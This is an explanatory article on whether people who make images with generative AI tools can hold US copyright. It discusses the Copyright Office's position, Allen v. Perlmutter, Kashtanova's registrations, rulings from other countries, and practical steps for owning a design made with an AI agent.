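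The U.S. Copyright Office prompted Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about light, focus and setting. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood specified in the prompt. Gemini also determined the cat's breed, pose and facial expression, which the prompt left open, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. A second run with the same prompt produced a very different cat. The Office adds that some systems rewrite a prompt before using it, which moves the result further from what the user typed.

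The missing wood is a failure to follow the prompt, and image models have since become better at following prompts. But the user never mentioned the breed, so even a model that follows prompts perfectly would have to choose one. The Office accepts that its conclusion could change if users gain more control over the expressive details, and says that more automatic rewriting of prompts could strengthen that conclusion.

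In the Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt many times does not make the user the author. The Office says that effort doesn't count and that each new prompt is another roll of the dice, after which the user merely accepts what the system has made. That comparison fits someone who resubmits the same words, but adding "in a courtyard" changes which results are likely. How much that helps depends on the model, and Vafa and colleagues found that revising often brought people no closer to their goal.

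Some commenters disagreed with the Office. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should be considered its author. The Intellectual Property Owners Association pointed out that a user who asks Midjourney for a city under water will get a city under water. But this doesn't answer the Office's argument, because thousands of different pictures fit that description and nobody owns the idea of an underwater city.

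### What the Office accepts instead

A person can own the parts of a picture that they made themselves. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face with roses by hand and asked an AI system to turn the drawing into a photorealistic cyborg. The outline of the face, the position of its features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves were still recognisable in the result. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the work, but only for the human drawing visible in it, excluding the realistic lips, the lighting and the shadows.

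Kashtanova made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with pictures from Midjourney. The Copyright Office accepted copyright in the text and in Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of words and images, but not in the images themselves. *Copyright Office denies Jason Allen was author of Theatre D'Opera image* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023) notes that Kashtanova had used hundreds of prompts to keep the main character consistent across 24 images.

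Editing can also count as authorship. The Copyright Office says that tools for regenerating a marked region of a picture can let a person control where individual elements go. Whether the changes are creative enough for copyright depends on the case. Using AI to suggest ideas or to remove a stray object from a scene does not affect an author's rights, and a film with AI-made special effects can still be copyrighted as a whole.

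The limits of this approach are already in dispute. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, partly because it judged that his photograph was not clearly visible in the new image. According to Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026), Sahni sued in May 2026, and critics say that the Office claims to judge each case on its facts but in practice refuses anything in which AI shaped the expression. Kashtanova's cyborg is a counterexample to the broadest version of that criticism, but the Office does apply something close to a general rule to pictures made by prompts alone.

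### 624 prompts and one refusal

The main court test of the Office's reasoning is *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal district court in Colorado. In 2022, Jason Allen won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made using Midjourney. He applied to register it that September, named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. The Office learned of his use of Midjourney from press coverage and asked him how he had made the picture.

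Allen's answers appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, each of which returned four images. He chose one and asked for variations, and Midjourney made four more in a similar style and composition. He picked one of those, enlarged it and retouched it in Photoshop. He told the Office that his prompts covered subject, tone, colours, composition and era, among other things, but he refused to disclose the wording and compared doing so to explaining a magic trick.

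The U.S. Copyright Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had made. He declined, and the Office refused registration three times. The last refusal, *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023), was based on the finding that the picture contained more than a trivial amount of AI-made material. The Office did not object to his use of AI, but it would not let him claim the whole picture.

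Allen argues that Midjourney is a tool like a camera, that he chose the scene, the elements and the tone, and that he refined the idea more than 600 times. In his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he adds that nobody could call the picture "garden variety", because it "literally won a state art competition". The Office objects that most of the creative details did not come from Allen, and replies that it never found the picture uncreative.

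The argument over Allen's 624 attempts is partly about how much information his choices conveyed. He saw at least 2,496 images. If each was equally likely to be chosen, choosing one conveyed about 11 bits, and choosing among its four variations added two more. If each of 624 choices had shaped the next four images, together they could have conveyed up to 1,248 bits. The U.S. Copyright Office says in its brief that the record contains no evidence that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one, and that Allen could only accept or reject a whole image. The second claim seems to conflict with the variations feature described in the same brief, which let him carry one image's style and composition into new images.

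The prompts may have conveyed much more than the choices did. Allen kept them secret, so the Office could not compare his words with the picture.

### Where the case stands

In August 2025, Allen asked the court to rule in his favour, and in January 2026 the government asked it to rule against him. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. On 25 November, *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) still described the lawsuit as pending.

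The ruling may settle less than either side hopes. The court is reviewing an agency's decision, so it must decide whether the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal was arbitrary or contrary to law, using only the evidence the Office had. It could rule on the narrow ground that Allen should have disclaimed the Midjourney image. The government says that if Allen wins, the court should have the Office reconsider his application rather than order registration. The Office also states in a footnote that the case does not concern the newer models, released from early 2025 onward, that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English.

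In an earlier case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Stephen Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author of a picture and claimed no human contribution. A federal appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. As Mondaq explains, the appeals court expressly did not decide how much direction a person must give an AI tool to count as the author. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether Allen is one.

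### Whether chance defeats authorship

Photographers also leave much to a machine and to luck. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait by the photographer Sarony, who had posed his subject, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. Allen relies on this case. Some people who wrote to the Office also cited Jackson Pollock, who splattered paint on his canvases, and nature photographers who leave a camera running and wait for an animal.

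The U.S. Copyright Office replies that Pollock chose the colours, number of layers and texture, and placed the paint with his own movements. The nature photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. On this view, an unpredictable work can still have an author if a person controlled enough of what makes it expressive.

Predictability is different from control. Someone who reuses a prompt and seed to make a second poster can predict the result almost perfectly, but has decided no more of it than they did of the first. A photographer who leaves a camera in a wood doesn't know whether a fox will appear, but has still decided how the picture will frame it.

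The Office does use variation as evidence, however. In one of its examples, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green jugs whose different shapes, shades and eyes show how much those three words left open.

A harder objection is that photographers need to do so little. Someone who takes a quick picture on a phone chooses where to stand and when to tap, and software sets the focus and exposure. A user whose prompt specifies the subject, light, colours and composition has arguably made more decisions. The Office answers that "soft lighting" is only an idea, whereas Sarony arranged the light in the room. This answer works well for short prompts but less well for longer ones, because the difference between an idea and its expression is a matter of degree, and the Office concedes that a highly detailed prompt could contain expressive elements.

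Photography law suggests a compromise that neither side has proposed. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, a case that both sides cite, an appeals court found that a photographer's copyright did not cover a father carrying his daughter on his back, their clothes or the church behind them. A court could likewise protect only the features of an image that the prompt specified. An organiser who described a particular arrangement of children, lanterns and a doorway could then object to someone copying that arrangement, but not to someone using the same lantern design.

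Allen also argues that an artist can adopt an accident. In 1951, a court remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could claim the resulting variation as his own. The government answers that the engraver still made the slip, while Midjourney generated all of Allen's image. The law professor Daniel Gervais compares the user to a customer who enters a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one. The comparison isn't exact, because the gallery's painting already existed, but commissioning a new painting doesn't make someone its author either.

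### Other countries

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in a case about an image that a man had made with Stable Diffusion. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the court also started from the premise that an author must be human, but it found that the man was the author because his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his personal expression. The decision does not bind other Chinese courts.

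The Beijing court treated choosing and adjusting prompts as creative work that the picture expressed, while the US Copyright Office treats it as giving instructions and accepting a result. Under the Beijing court's reasoning, Allen's copyright claim might well have succeeded, although he would probably have had to reveal his prompts.

Japanese guidelines from 2024 fall between the two. They call for case-by-case decisions that consider the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and any later human changes. A British law that predates generative AI gives copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. That might cover an organiser who delegates everything, but when the US report appeared, no court had applied the provision to AI and the British government was consulting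 on whether to change it.

### Owning a delegated design

In the United States, delegating a design efficiently gives the user the weakest claim to own it. If the organiser approves one picture of the courtyard and lets an agent do the rest, the agent writes the prompts and the image model determines the expressive details. The organiser has supplied a brief and an approval, and on the Office's reasoning neither amounts to authorship. This parallels Kreminski's point that a one-line request spreads very little intent over a large work, although the legal question is who determined particular features, not what percentage came from the user.

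The organiser can strengthen the claim by making something that remains in the finished work. They could write the text, lay out the poster and web page, and sketch the courtyard for the system to paint without changing the arrangement. The layout alone may not be enough for the poster, because the Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements. The organiser would also be wise to keep the sketch, the prompts, the first output and the later versions, since the Office asked Allen for this kind of evidence.

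In the United States, copyright begins when a person creates a work, but the owner generally cannot sue for infringement until the U.S. Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to register it. If the work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-made content, the applicant has to disclose that content and exclude it from the claim, which a brief statement can do. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI.

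Brooks (2026), in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, warns that a company without copyright in its AI-made designs may be unable to stop competitors from copying them, may have trouble enforcing licences, and may be worth less to a buyer. A contract with a designer doesn't solve this by itself, because the designer cannot transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. The client needs to ask which parts the designer made by hand and which came from a prompt.

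How much this matters depends on how long the design will be used. If the poster comes down after Friday's concert, the organiser may not mind if someone on the next street copies the picture. A café that wants to use a picture on its sign and menus for ten years has a better reason to start with a drawing.
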